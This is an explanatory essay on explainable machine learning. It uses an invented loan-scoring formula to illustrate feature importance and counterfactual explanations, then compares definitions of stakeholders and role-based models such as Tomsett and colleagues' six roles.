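# Who needs explanations of machine-learning systems, and why their needs cannot be read off their roles

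## Machine-learning systems, explanations and a loan example

Explainable machine learning is the study of how to explain to people why a computer system trained on data produced a particular result, or how such a system behaves in general. Lenders use these systems to score loan applicants, doctors use them to suggest diagnoses, and judges in some countries use them to estimate whether a defendant would be dangerous on bail. People have different stakes in a system. One person's loan depends on the result, while another person reads it off a screen and passes it on. Others audit, manage or build the system.

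Researchers have often dealt with this variety by grouping people by role or by knowledge of machine learning, then inferring from the group what each person needs explained. This inference is convenient but unreliable, and understanding why requires first knowing what an explanation can contain.

### A model that fits on one line

A trained model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into a number or a category. The facts are called input features, and the number or category is called the model's prediction, or output. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs match a record of past cases as closely as possible. A lender's record would typically list past loans and whether each was repaid.

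Here is an invented model with three features:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 2 × debt ratio + 10 × years at address

Income is in thousands a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments. The invented lender approves anyone who scores 480 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 35 percent and four years at the same address scores 300 + 160 − 70 + 40 = 430, so the lender refuses the loan.

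The threshold of 480 is not part of the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two steps in general form, in which a function produces a score and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 420, this applicant would have received the loan on the same prediction. So the question "why was I refused?" can be about the score or about the threshold.

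A machine-learning system also includes more than its model. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines the system as one or more models, the data used to train them, any interface through which people use them, and the documentation. Different companies may own these parts. A loan officer usually uses the interface and may never see anything like the line above.

### Why the reasons can be hard to see

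Anyone who has the invented formula can see exactly how it works. Real models are often much larger. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) described models whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent variables, and large language models now have many billions. No single weight in such a model has a meaning as plain as "ten points for each year at the address". Publishing the code does little to solve this. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) point out that most users cannot work out from raw code and data how a model might help or harm them.

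A lender may also withhold its reasons to protect a trade secret, or because it fears that applicants will game a formula they can read. Or it may not know the reasons itself, perhaps because it bought the system from another company. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK finance, surveyed firms about their AI systems in 2026; 196 firms answered, 105 of them in full, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had bought, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). For bought systems, 81 percent relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. Firms rated their own knowledge, so I would not rely on either percentage alone, but the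 gap between them is large. Bought systems made up more than half of those that firms rated most important.

### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish several terms that people often use interchangeably. An *explanation* is information a system provides about the cause of an output, and an *interpretation* is the understanding a person gains from it. *Explainability* is the degree to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs. *Transparency* is the degree to which it provides information about its inner workings and training data. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a particular person gains, and can use, the information that explanations and transparency provide.

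Interpretability in this sense depends on the person as well as the system. Suppose the lender sends the applicant a thin explanation: "Your score was 430 and you needed 480; your debt ratio is 35 percent." A reader who knows what a debt ratio is can start doing something about it, while a reader who has never met the term learns only that the loan was refused. The system is more interpretable to the first reader, even though both received the same letter. Publishing the formula would raise transparency, but it too would help some readers more than others. This dependence on the reader explains the paper's title and its proposal to analyse interpretability through six roles that people can occupy around a system.

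ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. This definition makes the audience part of explainability, whereas Tomsett and colleagues made it part of interpretability. Two documents that require an "explainable" system can therefore require different things.

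The 2018 definition of an explanation also covers only single outputs. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish a *local* explanation, which accounts for the model's behaviour on one input, from a *global* explanation, which accounts for the model as a whole. "Your four years gave you 20 fewer points than the average applicant got for time at the address" is local, and "Each year at the address adds ten points" is global. In the invented model, the global statement holds for every applicant. In a more complicated model, an extra year might help one applicant and do nothing for another, so a short global statement would at best summarise the model's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations, and none reported using global techniques in a deployed system.

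### Feature importance

The most common technique in those interviews was *feature importance*, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to the output, usually relative to the model's average prediction. If the average applicant to the invented lender earns 50,000, has a debt ratio of 30 percent and has lived at one address for six years, that applicant scores 300 + 200 − 60 + 60 = 500. The refused applicant's score is 70 points lower.

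We can divide the 70 points by starting with the average applicant and swapping in the refused applicant's values one at a time. Income lowers the score from 500 to 460, the debt ratio lowers it to 450, and the years at the address lower it to 430.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Change that would suffice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 4 × (40 − 50) = −40 | 12.5 more |
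| Debt ratio (percent) | 35 | 30 | −2 × (35 − 30) = −10 | 25 points lower |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | 10 × (4 − 6) = −20 | 5 more |
| Score | 430 | 500 | −70 | 50 points needed |

Each feature's contribution is its weight times the distance of its value from the average. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that this rule gives the *Shapley values* of a linear model whose features are statistically independent. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and their contributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this property efficiency. In real data, income and debt ratio are probably correlated, and the rule then no longer applies as it stands.

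In the invented model, the order of the swaps makes no difference. The order does matter if the lender adds a 30-point bonus for people who have both an income of at least 50,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30 percent. The reference applicant gets the bonus and the refused applicant does not, and the lost 30 points are attributed to whichever of the two features changes first. The Shapley value averages over every possible order, so it attributes 15 of those points to each feature, and the contributions become −55, −25 and −20. The computation needed for exact averaging grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical tools approximate the average.

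The contributions also depend on the comparison group. Against applicants who average an income of 42,000, a debt ratio of 20 percent and six years at one address, the original model's contributions are −8 for income, −30 for debt ratio and −20 for time at address. Income made the largest contribution in the earlier comparison and makes the smallest in this one, though neither list is wrong.

The applicant also cannot work out from the contributions what to do. Raising income to the average would recover all 40 points lost on income, but the score would then be 470, which is still a refusal. One firm that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed works with lenders and converts contributions into percentages of "the decision". By that method, income accounts for 57 percent of this refusal and the debt ratio for 14 percent. Lowering the debt ratio to 10 percent would get the applicant the loan with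 nothing else changed, although the 14 percent figure might suggest that paying off debt could not be enough.

### Counterfactual explanations

The last column of the table contains *counterfactual explanations*, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Researchers usually credit Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper with the idea, though *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) traces it to work by Martens and Provost in 2014.

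In the standard formulation, a computer searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The invented applicant needs 50 more points, which could come from an extra 12,500 of income, a debt ratio 25 percentage points lower, or five more years at the address. A combination of 5,000 more income, a debt ratio ten percentage points lower and one more year would also be enough. Years and money have no natural exchange rate, so someone has to choose a measure of distance to determine which change is smallest. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further, arguing that the change worth knowing about is the one the applicant would find least burdensome, and that applicants differ in what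 they find burdensome.

A counterfactual describes only the system. Five more years at the address would have raised the applicant's score, but this does not show that staying at an address makes anyone more likely to repay. A counterfactual also holds every other input fixed, which people often cannot do. If the applicant moves house to take a job that pays 12,500 more, years at address drops to zero, the score comes to 440, and the lender refuses again.

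With the invented formula, the applicant could at least have worked that out in advance. Günther and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a bank advises a 32-year-old to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant plans to save the money over two years, assuming that being 34 by then will not matter and that saving more than the advised amount cannot hurt. Both assumptions may hold in a simple model, but either can fail in a complex one, even if the advice was a correct counterfactual on the day the bank gave it. The applicant cannot tell from the advice which kind of model the bank uses. Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" that states when the advice holds. In one of their examples, from a small model trained on German credit data, the applicant is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks, and the card adds that this advice holds only as long as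 the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition I doubt many applicants would have guessed.

A language model can be asked directly what change to the input would have reversed its prediction, without a search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on three small prediction tasks. After each model made a prediction and proposed a change, the researchers fed the changed input back in a fresh session to see whether the prediction reversed. On the task of predicting a person's income, 97 percent of the proposals worked, but across the tasks the proposed changes tended to be far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, one model answered in 46 percent of cases with the largest house the data allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change,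 the success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent. In the invented loan example, the first kind of answer is "earn 500,000", which is true but doesn't help the applicant, and the second is "earn 45,000", which yields a score of 450 and another refusal. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better, although the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task.

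### Which fact for whom?

Several different statements are true of one loan refusal by a three-feature formula. The applicant scored 430, and the threshold was 480. The applicant's income earned 40 fewer points than the average income would have. Each year at an address adds ten points for any applicant. A debt ratio 25 points lower would have been enough for approval.

Wachter and colleagues write that a person might want an explanation in order to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The invented applicant could want any of these. Someone planning to reapply can use the 12,500 figure if they expect a raise. Someone who suspects a clerical error needs to see that the lender recorded a debt ratio of 35 percent, and has no use for advice on lowering it. Someone who thinks the ten points a year are unfair to tenants, who tend to move more often than owners,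 needs the global rule. An auditor who has never heard of this applicant might need the same rule.

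## Who counts as a stakeholder

Researchers call both the refused applicant and the auditor *stakeholders*. The word comes from management theory. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) traces it to R. Edward Freeman, who introduced it in 1984, and distinguishes a wide sense from a narrow one. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its purpose. In the narrow sense, stakeholders are only those whose support the organisation needs in order to exist. A lender can survive without the people it turns away, so refused applicants are stakeholders only in the wide sense.

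Researchers on explainable machine learning disagree in much the same way. This matters in practice because a team will usually ask what the stakeholders on its list need explained, and is unlikely to ask about anyone it left off.

### Competing definitions

Bhatt and colleagues define a stakeholder as anyone who wants a model to be explainable, will use the explanation, or is affected by decisions based on the model's output.

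In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) start from a dictionary definition of a stakeholder as someone "involved in or affected by a course of action". They include people who decide where to deploy a system and people who set the rules for its use. In their view, deciding to install a diagnosis system makes a hospital manager a stakeholder. Under Bhatt and colleagues' definition, the same manager would count only if they wanted an explanation, read one, or felt the effects of the system's decisions.

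*Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) defines a stakeholder as someone who has invested in AI, either by directly supporting research and development or by having "a vested interest in the success of the AI". This definition covers an investor in the lender's software supplier, but it might not cover a refused applicant, who has invested nothing and may want the lender to scrap the system. Hoffman and colleagues do not apply the definition strictly, since they also suggest adding rights advocates and guardians to other researchers' lists of stakeholder groups, and few rights advocates have a vested interest in a system's success.

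*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "stakeholder" only for people and organisations that are not experts in AI but use it to provide a service. In its hiring example, the stakeholder is the company, which gains rejected candidates' trust by giving them explanations. So "explanations for stakeholders" could mean explanations for the candidates or for the company that rejected them.

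### Six hard cases

A test from business ethics is a useful comparison because it is based on what an organisation owes people rather than how it affects them. Phillips (2004), in *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, holds that stakeholders are, at a minimum, the groups from whom an organisation has voluntarily accepted benefits. Accepting the benefits obliges the organisation to treat those groups fairly. The table applies this test and three of the definitions to people around the invented lender. The definitions are short, so some of the answers are open to argument.

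| Person or group | Bhatt and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues | Phillips: does the lender owe them fairness as stakeholders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Applicant's family | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person whose data trained the model, unaware of it | No | Arguably, as someone "involved" | No | Yes |
| Neighbourhood refused credit | Yes, as individuals | Yes, as a group | No | Only if the lender has benefited from it |
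| Competing lender | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Activist with no personal loss | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

Suppose a lender trains a model on thousands of loan records, including one from a person who repaid the loan years ago and never applied for another. This person does not want an explanation, will not read one, and is not the subject of any decision the model informs, so they are not a stakeholder under Bhatt and colleagues' definition. They would become one if a journalist revealed how the lender had used the data and they then asked about the model. A lender could therefore limit who counts as a stakeholder by not disclosing how it uses people's data.

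Phillips's test avoids this problem because it requires the organisation to have accepted the benefit voluntarily, but does not require the other party to know about it. Phillips was writing about groups such as financiers, employees and customers, so applying the test to people whose data is used for training is an extension, though a natural one. Researchers have not agreed on how to think of these people. Ajmani and colleagues report that researchers working on predicting mental health describe the people behind the data sometimes as patients and sometimes as social media users, and that this confusion can lead to very different ways of handling their data.

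If stakeholders are all the people a decision affects, a loan applicant's family plausibly counts, since a refusal may keep the whole household in a flat that is too small for it. But the seller of the house also loses a buyer and the estate agent loses a commission, so the same definition would include them too.

The invented model adds ten points for each year at an address, so it may lead the lender to refuse nearly everyone in a district of short-term tenants. Local shops may then close, which hurts residents who never applied. Every refusal letter could be accurate and still not reveal the pattern. Langer and colleagues explicitly allow groups to be affected parties, so the district can count as one. Phillips counts local communities among the typical stakeholders, but his test depends on the benefits the lender has accepted from them. A lender that has never done business in a district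 has accepted few, so on this test it owes a neighbourhood less as a stakeholder the more completely it excludes it.

The competitor and the activist both qualify under Bhatt and colleagues' definition because they want the model explained. Phillips separates *normative* stakeholders, to whom an organisation has obligations, from *derivative* stakeholders, who only have the power to help or harm it. He treats competitors and activist groups as derivative. Managers may have to spend a lot of time on an activist campaign that threatens the firm, but they do so for the sake of its normative stakeholders. This seems right for the competitor but less convincing for an activist who speaks for the tenants, since the tenants may have a strong claim even if the activist has none.

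### The prison owner and the alien legislator

Ajmani and colleagues test another definition more formally, this one from *value-sensitive design*, a method for building technology in which designers identify people's values early on. It is narrower than the definition from management theory, because being able to affect a system is not enough to make someone a stakeholder. They reduce the method's account of stakeholders to two premises: a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with a system or it affects them, and designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder. They then imagine a tool that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will offend again, and they vary the person while keeping the tool the same.

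A judge interacts with the tool and so is a stakeholder. The owner of a for-profit prison is one too, because if the tool overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and the owner will earn more. By the second premise, designers should value the owner's perspective. Ajmani and colleagues find this absurd. They do not expect designers to consult prison owners, but they object that the concept provides no grounds for leaving them out. Proponents of value-sensitive design can reply that designers are supposed to concentrate on *key* stakeholders, whom the technology implicates significantly. But the tool implicates the prison owner significantly as well, and the method leaves the choice of key stakeholders to the designer.

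Much of the absurdity comes from the second premise. The definition is troubling only if being listed as a stakeholder entitles a person to influence. An auditor would want to know that somebody profits when the tool overestimates risk, so designers could list the prison owner and still give no weight to the owner's wish for more prisoners.

Ajmani and colleagues also argue that the definition leaves out people who belong, such as legislators, who never use the tool and are hardly affected by it. Angry voters might remove a legislator from office, but some legislators might serve for life. A legislator might also stand trial one day, but so might anyone, and a corrupt legislator would then have a stronger claim to be a stakeholder than an honest one. To rule out these replies, they introduce a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected. It lives light-years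 away and does not care what happens here, so the tool cannot affect it. The definition therefore excludes it, even though it has the authority to decide whether courts may use the tool. The wide sense from management theory would include it because it can affect what happens to the tool. Langer and colleagues would also include it because they count the people who make the rules.

### Legitimacy, power and urgency

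For their first repair, Ajmani and colleagues draw on two works of management theory. Phillips provides a test of *legitimacy*, which a person passes if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. Mitchell and colleagues provide a scheme with three attributes: legitimacy, *power* (roughly, the ability to impose one's will) and *urgency* (how pressing a claim is). A stakeholder has at least one of these, and which ones they have helps to set their priority. A researcher who studies the tool and has a paper due next week has only urgency. Mitchell and colleagues compare such people to buzzing mosquitoes and rank them below anyone with legitimacy or power. A defendant awaiting sentence tomorrow has urgency and legitimacy but very little power.

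Ajmani and colleagues use only legitimacy to decide who counts as a stakeholder. They reason that the prison owner has no contract for the tool, and that the system owes the owner nothing beyond what it owes everybody, such as respect for basic human rights. The owner is therefore not a legitimate stakeholder, while the alien legislator is.

Both results are less secure than the formal presentation suggests. The prison owner is excluded only if there is no contract. If the prison company had paid for the tool, the owner would have a contractual claim and would count again, although the repair was meant to separate moral obligations from financial ones. In the legislator's case, the paper infers that the system has an obligation to the legislator because the people elected them. An election gives the legislator authority over the system, but the obligation follows only with the further premise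 that whoever runs a system must answer to those with legitimate authority over it. That premise is plausible, but the paper does not state it. The full three-attribute scheme would not exclude the prison owner either, since an owner who funds political campaigns has power, and one attribute is enough to count.

The second repair keeps the definition from value-sensitive design but ranks the stakeholders. It draws on critical race theory, which, as Ajmani and colleagues use it, requires researchers to put the perspectives of systemically marginalised people first. If a previously convicted member of a racial minority and the prison owner disagree about the tool, designers should give priority to the convicted person, though the owner is still a stakeholder. This ranking settles the paper's example, but it would not help designers choose between a defendant and a crime victim from the same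 marginalised community.

Arguments of this kind can show what a definition commits people to, but not what judges or defendants think. Ajmani and colleagues say that a thought experiment is no substitute for interviewing them.

### What a boundary gains and loses

The case for limiting who counts as a stakeholder is that a word covering everyone gives no guidance. In principle, every person on the planet could be an indirect stakeholder in a widely used system. Phillips, in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, calls the breadth of the idea one of its greatest strengths and one of its main liabilities, because people can use it to support nearly any position. A lender with one researcher and one month cannot study the needs of everyone its decisions affect, so it needs a reason to start with the applicants it refused rather than the estate agents.

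But a boundary based on obligation can exclude the wrong people. The invented lender has accepted little from the refused applicant beyond an application form and perhaps a fee. Phillips also holds that a group's say in decisions should grow with its contribution, which would give investors a large say and refused applicants almost none, even though the applicants are harmed when the model is wrong about them. van de Ven (2005) points out in *Human rights as a normative basis for stakeholder legitimacy* that, in then-recent versions of stakeholder theory, a claim based solely on human rights did not make anyone a stakeholder. Under those versions, someone refused a loan because of their ethnicity could have a serious complaint against the lender without being one of its stakeholders.

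People have human rights whether or not they count as stakeholders, as defenders of a narrow boundary can point out. But a design team that consults only its stakeholders may never hear complaints from anyone else. Stapleton and colleagues, cited by Ajmani and colleagues, found that involving parents in the design of child-welfare algorithms gave a fuller picture of how the algorithms might fail. An agency that consulted only the groups it had benefited from might not have asked the parents.

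It is better to count a wide range of people as stakeholders and to argue separately about what each person should get. The competitor can then count as a stakeholder without receiving the formula.

### Using a system, receiving an explanation and being owed one

Being a stakeholder, using the system, receiving an explanation and being owed one are four different things. A loan officer uses the lender's system, and the applicant usually does not, but the term "end user" can cover both. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which describes the loan officer. In their abstract, though, they refer to "end users affected by the model", which sounds more like the applicant.

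Their list of eight deployed uses of explanations shows that the people who receive an explanation may have little stake in the decision. In five of the eight, the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, some of them in quality assurance. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to the people whose loans, insurance or posts were at issue. Engineers also received the counterfactual explanations that one healthcare organisation produced for a model concerned with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The list is a selection from interviews published in 2020, so it is weak evidence of how common each arrangement is today.

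Some organisations had privacy as one reason to withhold explanations, since certain explanations make it easier to infer a model's training data. An explanation given to a loan applicant could then expose data about someone who repaid a loan years ago, and the lender would have to weigh one stakeholder's claim against the other's.

Wanting an explanation does not entitle someone to it. Langer and colleagues give the example of a candidate who asks why they scored badly on a recruitment test. A full answer might let future candidates game the test and make it useless, so the request may not be justified, even though the candidate is plainly a stakeholder. A person whose old loan record was used to train a model may be owed an account of how the lender used it, even if they never asked for one.

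## Sorting people by their role

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports that researchers sort stakeholders either by what they know or by their role, meaning their position in relation to the system. At a lender, the roles might include applicant, loan officer, engineer and auditor. Roles are easier to find out because the lender can usually tell from its own records who entered the data and who applied for the loan, but it would have to ask or test those people to learn what they know.

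Tomsett and colleagues proposed one of the more detailed lists of roles, which they call a "first draft". They developed it by discussing scenarios and drawing on earlier papers, rather than by observing people at work. Other researchers have since reused it.

### Six roles around one system

In this role-based model, an *ecosystem* consists of one machine-learning system and everyone who interacts with it or is affected by it. An ecosystem always includes creators, operators and executors, and usually decision subjects. It includes data subjects only if the creators trained the system on personal data, and examiners only while someone is inspecting the system.

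| Role | Position | Goal | Information that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the system | Improve its performance, such as accuracy, efficiency or safety | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Enters inputs and receives outputs | Give the system the right data or question, and pass useful information to the executor | Explanations; also transparency, if asking good questions takes some knowledge of the internals |
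| Executor | Makes decisions informed by the outputs | Make good decisions | Explanations; rarely transparency, unless also an operator |
| Decision subject | Feels the effects of the decision | Learn why the executor decided as they did, or challenge or change the decision | Explanations; sometimes transparency |
| Data subject | Has personal data in the training set | Protect their privacy, and learn how their data affects decisions about others | Transparency only, unless also an operator |
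| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | Check safety, compliance or past decisions | Explanations and transparency |

In the last column, transparency has the paper's sense of information about the system's inner workings and training data.

One of the paper's scenarios is a loan application, so its roles easily fit the invented lender. The creators are the lender and its engineers, or a software company if the lender bought the system. Tomsett and colleagues divide creators into *owners*, who hold the intellectual property, and *implementers*, who build the system. The operator is the customer-facing employee who enters the applicant's details and reads the score of 430. The executor is the senior employee who set the threshold at 480. The decision subject is the refused applicant. The data subjects are earlier applicants and anyone else whose data the lender obtained. Tomsett and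 colleagues think this group probably includes most people who use financial services. The examiners are regulators and the financial ombudsman, an official who handles customers' complaints.

Sorting people by role helps an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" The creators chose the formula behind the score, and the executor chose the threshold. Of these people, the applicant will meet only the operator, who chose neither the formula nor the threshold.

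Data subjects are the only group whose entry does not include explanations. Tomsett and colleagues reason that data subjects do not see the system's outputs, so they have no use for explanations of them. They may instead want to know what will happen if they ask the lender to delete their data. Deleting the data does not change a neural network until someone retrains it. A *k-nearest-neighbour* model changes as soon as a case is deleted, because it scores each new applicant by looking up the most similar past cases. Someone who repaid a loan years ago and objects to the lender's use of the record would need to know which kind of model the lender uses.

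Examiners make the heaviest technical demands. An auditor who looks into a refusal from last year needs the explanation the system would have given then, so the lender must either have stored an explanation with every decision or be able to reproduce it exactly. If the auditor also wants to test "what if" cases, such as the same applicant with a lower debt ratio, the system has to respond as it would have at the time. Tomsett and colleagues warn that this could be very costly for models that keep learning from feedback. Lenders also have to prepare for these requests before they make their first decision.

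Tomsett and colleagues expected humans to fill most of the roles but thought machines might increasingly fill them. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on explainable business processes, already lists AI agents and connected software among the recipients of explanations.

### What the roles are good for

Writing down a goal for each role reveals conflicts. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender fears that applicants will game the scoring system. Tomsett and colleagues describe a similar conflict in web advertising. A visitor may want to know why a site showed them a particular advert so that they can hide the data behind it, but the site earns less from visitors who hide their data. Tomsett and colleagues credit Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, with noticing such mismatches. Weller argued that transparency sometimes makes outcomes worse, so researchers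 should ask which kinds help whom.

A list of roles does not show conflicts between people in the same role. A homeowner of twenty years and a tenant who moves every two years are both decision subjects of the invented model. Its rule about years at an address gives the homeowner 200 points and the tenant at most 20, so the tenant may want the lender to drop the rule.

Roles also help an owner plan who may see what. A lender could show an auditor explanations that point to a similar past case but withhold them from applicants, to protect earlier borrowers' privacy. It could also keep the model's weights from everyone except its creators, to protect its intellectual property. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that owners will ultimately decide how much each role sees, and they suggest that owners use the model of roles to direct their efforts "depending on their own goals". This is realistic,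 but a lender could also use the model of roles to work out which people it can safely tell the least.

An auditor can use the roles to decide whom to ask about what. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that regulators could check whether a system respects the rights of decision subjects and data subjects, or examine why executors made particular decisions and how far the system influenced them. At the invented lender, an auditor could ask the creators which records they used for training, the operator whether 35 percent was the correct debt ratio, and the executor why the threshold is 480. The loan officer could probably answer only the question about the debt ratio usefully.

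### Who decides on a loan?

In a footnote to the loan scenario, Tomsett and colleagues concede that customer-facing employees "will make a decision" based on the system's output, but count them as operators because senior staff have already settled the logic of that decision. They write that the employee "simply communicates the decision to the applicant".

This fits their definitions poorly. Executors are defined as receiving information from operators, as a commander does from military analysts in another of the paper's scenarios. But the senior employee who set the threshold of 480 may have done so months ago and does not need to hear about this applicant. The loan officer gives the result to the applicant instead. The table does not include explaining a decision to the person it affects among its goals, although the loan officer may spend much of the day doing this.

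Other researchers have assigned bank staff differently. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the six roles to a loan system in which tellers enter the data and back-office employees decide on each application. The tellers are operators, who must know, for instance, what format to use for a date of birth. The back-office employees are executors, who must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. In Zednik's account, operators ask what the system does, creators ask how it does it, and everyone else mostly asks why. Nakao and Yokota's *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) describes loan officers who decide on applications and use the system's results but do not usually operate it. In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, they are executors and not operators, the reverse of the original assignment.

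Both descriptions may be accurate for some banks, but more recent interviews describe an arrangement in which nobody at the branch decides. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States, including five bank employees whose systems approved or refused loans automatically. One banker said of refused customers: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call a worker who has to account for the system's decision an "explainer-of-record". Two of the five were branch managers, and they described refusals that seemed to ignore a customer's circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster. The system gave them few ways to record an exception or change the result, so their seniority did not make them executors. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that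 the label "operator" leaves out part of what some people's jobs involve.

The printed loan scenario also contains an error. It lists the lender's senior employees as the executor, then lists financial regulators and the ombudsman under "Executors" as well. The second label should evidently be "Examiners", since each of the other five scenarios has an entry for examiners and this one otherwise has none. Read literally, the list makes the regulator one of the people who decide on the loan.

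### Doctors, patients and drivers

In the medical scenario, a doctor enters a patient's data, and the system suggests a diagnosis or possible treatments. The doctor is clearly an operator and the patient the decision subject. Other patients and people who took part in medical studies are the data subjects, and a professional body such as the UK's General Medical Council is the examiner. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about who the executor is. The doctor uses the system's advice to make treatment decisions, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible for them. But the patient ultimately decides whether to have the treatment, or a parent or other representative does if the patient cannot. They list both the patient and the medical professionals as executors and call the matter "debatable".

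Even with the same patient, doctor and system, the disagreement affects what the model implies the patient needs to know. A patient who is only a decision subject wants to know why somebody else made a decision, perhaps to challenge it. A patient who is also an executor has a decision to make, and if they are terminally ill, a good decision depends on how they weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. They may therefore need to know how each treatment would affect both.

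A driver who uses a route-planning app is an operator because they enter the destination, an executor because they choose one of the suggested routes, and a decision subject because they have to drive it. If the app company trained its system on this driver's past journeys, the driver is also a data subject. Decision subjects usually ask why an executor made a certain decision, but this driver doesn't need to ask because they made the decision themselves. They might still want to know why the app put one route first, particularly if they would accept a longer drive for better scenery.

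The scenario lists only the driver as a decision subject, but the paper defines decision subjects as anyone the decision affects. That definition would include passengers, and might include the residents of a quiet street that the app recommends as a short cut. The loan scenario is also narrower than the definition, since it names the applicant but not the applicant's family. In practice, the paper uses the term for the person a decision is about.

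Tomsett and colleagues' model allows these overlaps, because one person can hold any combination of roles. In their scenario about bail, the defendant's lawyers become examiners only if there is an appeal. But some combinations defeat the purpose of separating the roles. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, studied a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They compared Langer and colleagues' five classes of stakeholder (users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators) with the roles in the European Union's AI Act, which puts most duties on the organisation that provides a system and the one that deploys it. The classes and the legal roles did not match one to one. Several bodies share the regulator's work under the Act, including national authorities and the European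 Commission. The researchers also concluded that the Act would let the provider of this system certify it without an outside inspector, so on one reading the developer could also act as regulator, or in Tomsett and colleagues' terms, the creator could also be the examiner.

### Other lists of the same people

In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) divided people by motive. The same five researchers published the six-role model that year, but this paper addresses the lack of agreement among researchers on what "explainable" meant. They attributed the disagreement to several communities using the word for different purposes. *Developers* want explanations to test and debug their applications. *Theorists* want to understand how neural networks work in general. *Ethicists*, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want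 assurance that systems are fair and accountable. *Users* want help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying what they did.

The six roles class developers and theorists together as creators, but dividing by motive separates them. It also groups together some people who have different roles. In the paper's example, an insurance company uses AI to decide whether to sell someone a policy and at what price. The employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the clients are all users. A client who thinks the price is unfair would gain little from being grouped with the director. Preece and colleagues partly allow for this in a footnote, where they say that decision subjects may belong with the users or with the ethicists, depending on how much power they feel they have over the system's effects.

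Their practical proposal, which depends less on the grouping, is one package of explanations with three layers, from which each recipient takes what they need. For a system that identifies animals in photographs, the first layer would highlight the parts of the image that led to the label "gorilla", mainly for developers and theorists. The second would name the gorilla features in those parts, mainly for developers and users. The third would show that the system does not label pictures of humans as gorillas, which matters most to users and ethicists. Nobody would then have to decide in advance whether a criminologist who built a prediction tool for their own research is a developer or a user. A lender with trade secrets would still have to decide who may see which layer.

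Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, grouped people by their part in an organisation's work on a model. *Builders* design and test it. *Breakers* look for problems with it, and include subject experts, product managers and auditors who check that it is legal. *Consumers* use its results, as bank representatives do when handling loan requests. The grouping is based on interviews with 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists and engineers, which helps explain why it covers colleagues but not loan applicants. It is more specific about subject experts than the six-role model, which counts a doctor who helps train a diagnosis system as a creator. Hong and colleagues would call the same doctor a breaker while they check the model and a consumer once they use it with patients.

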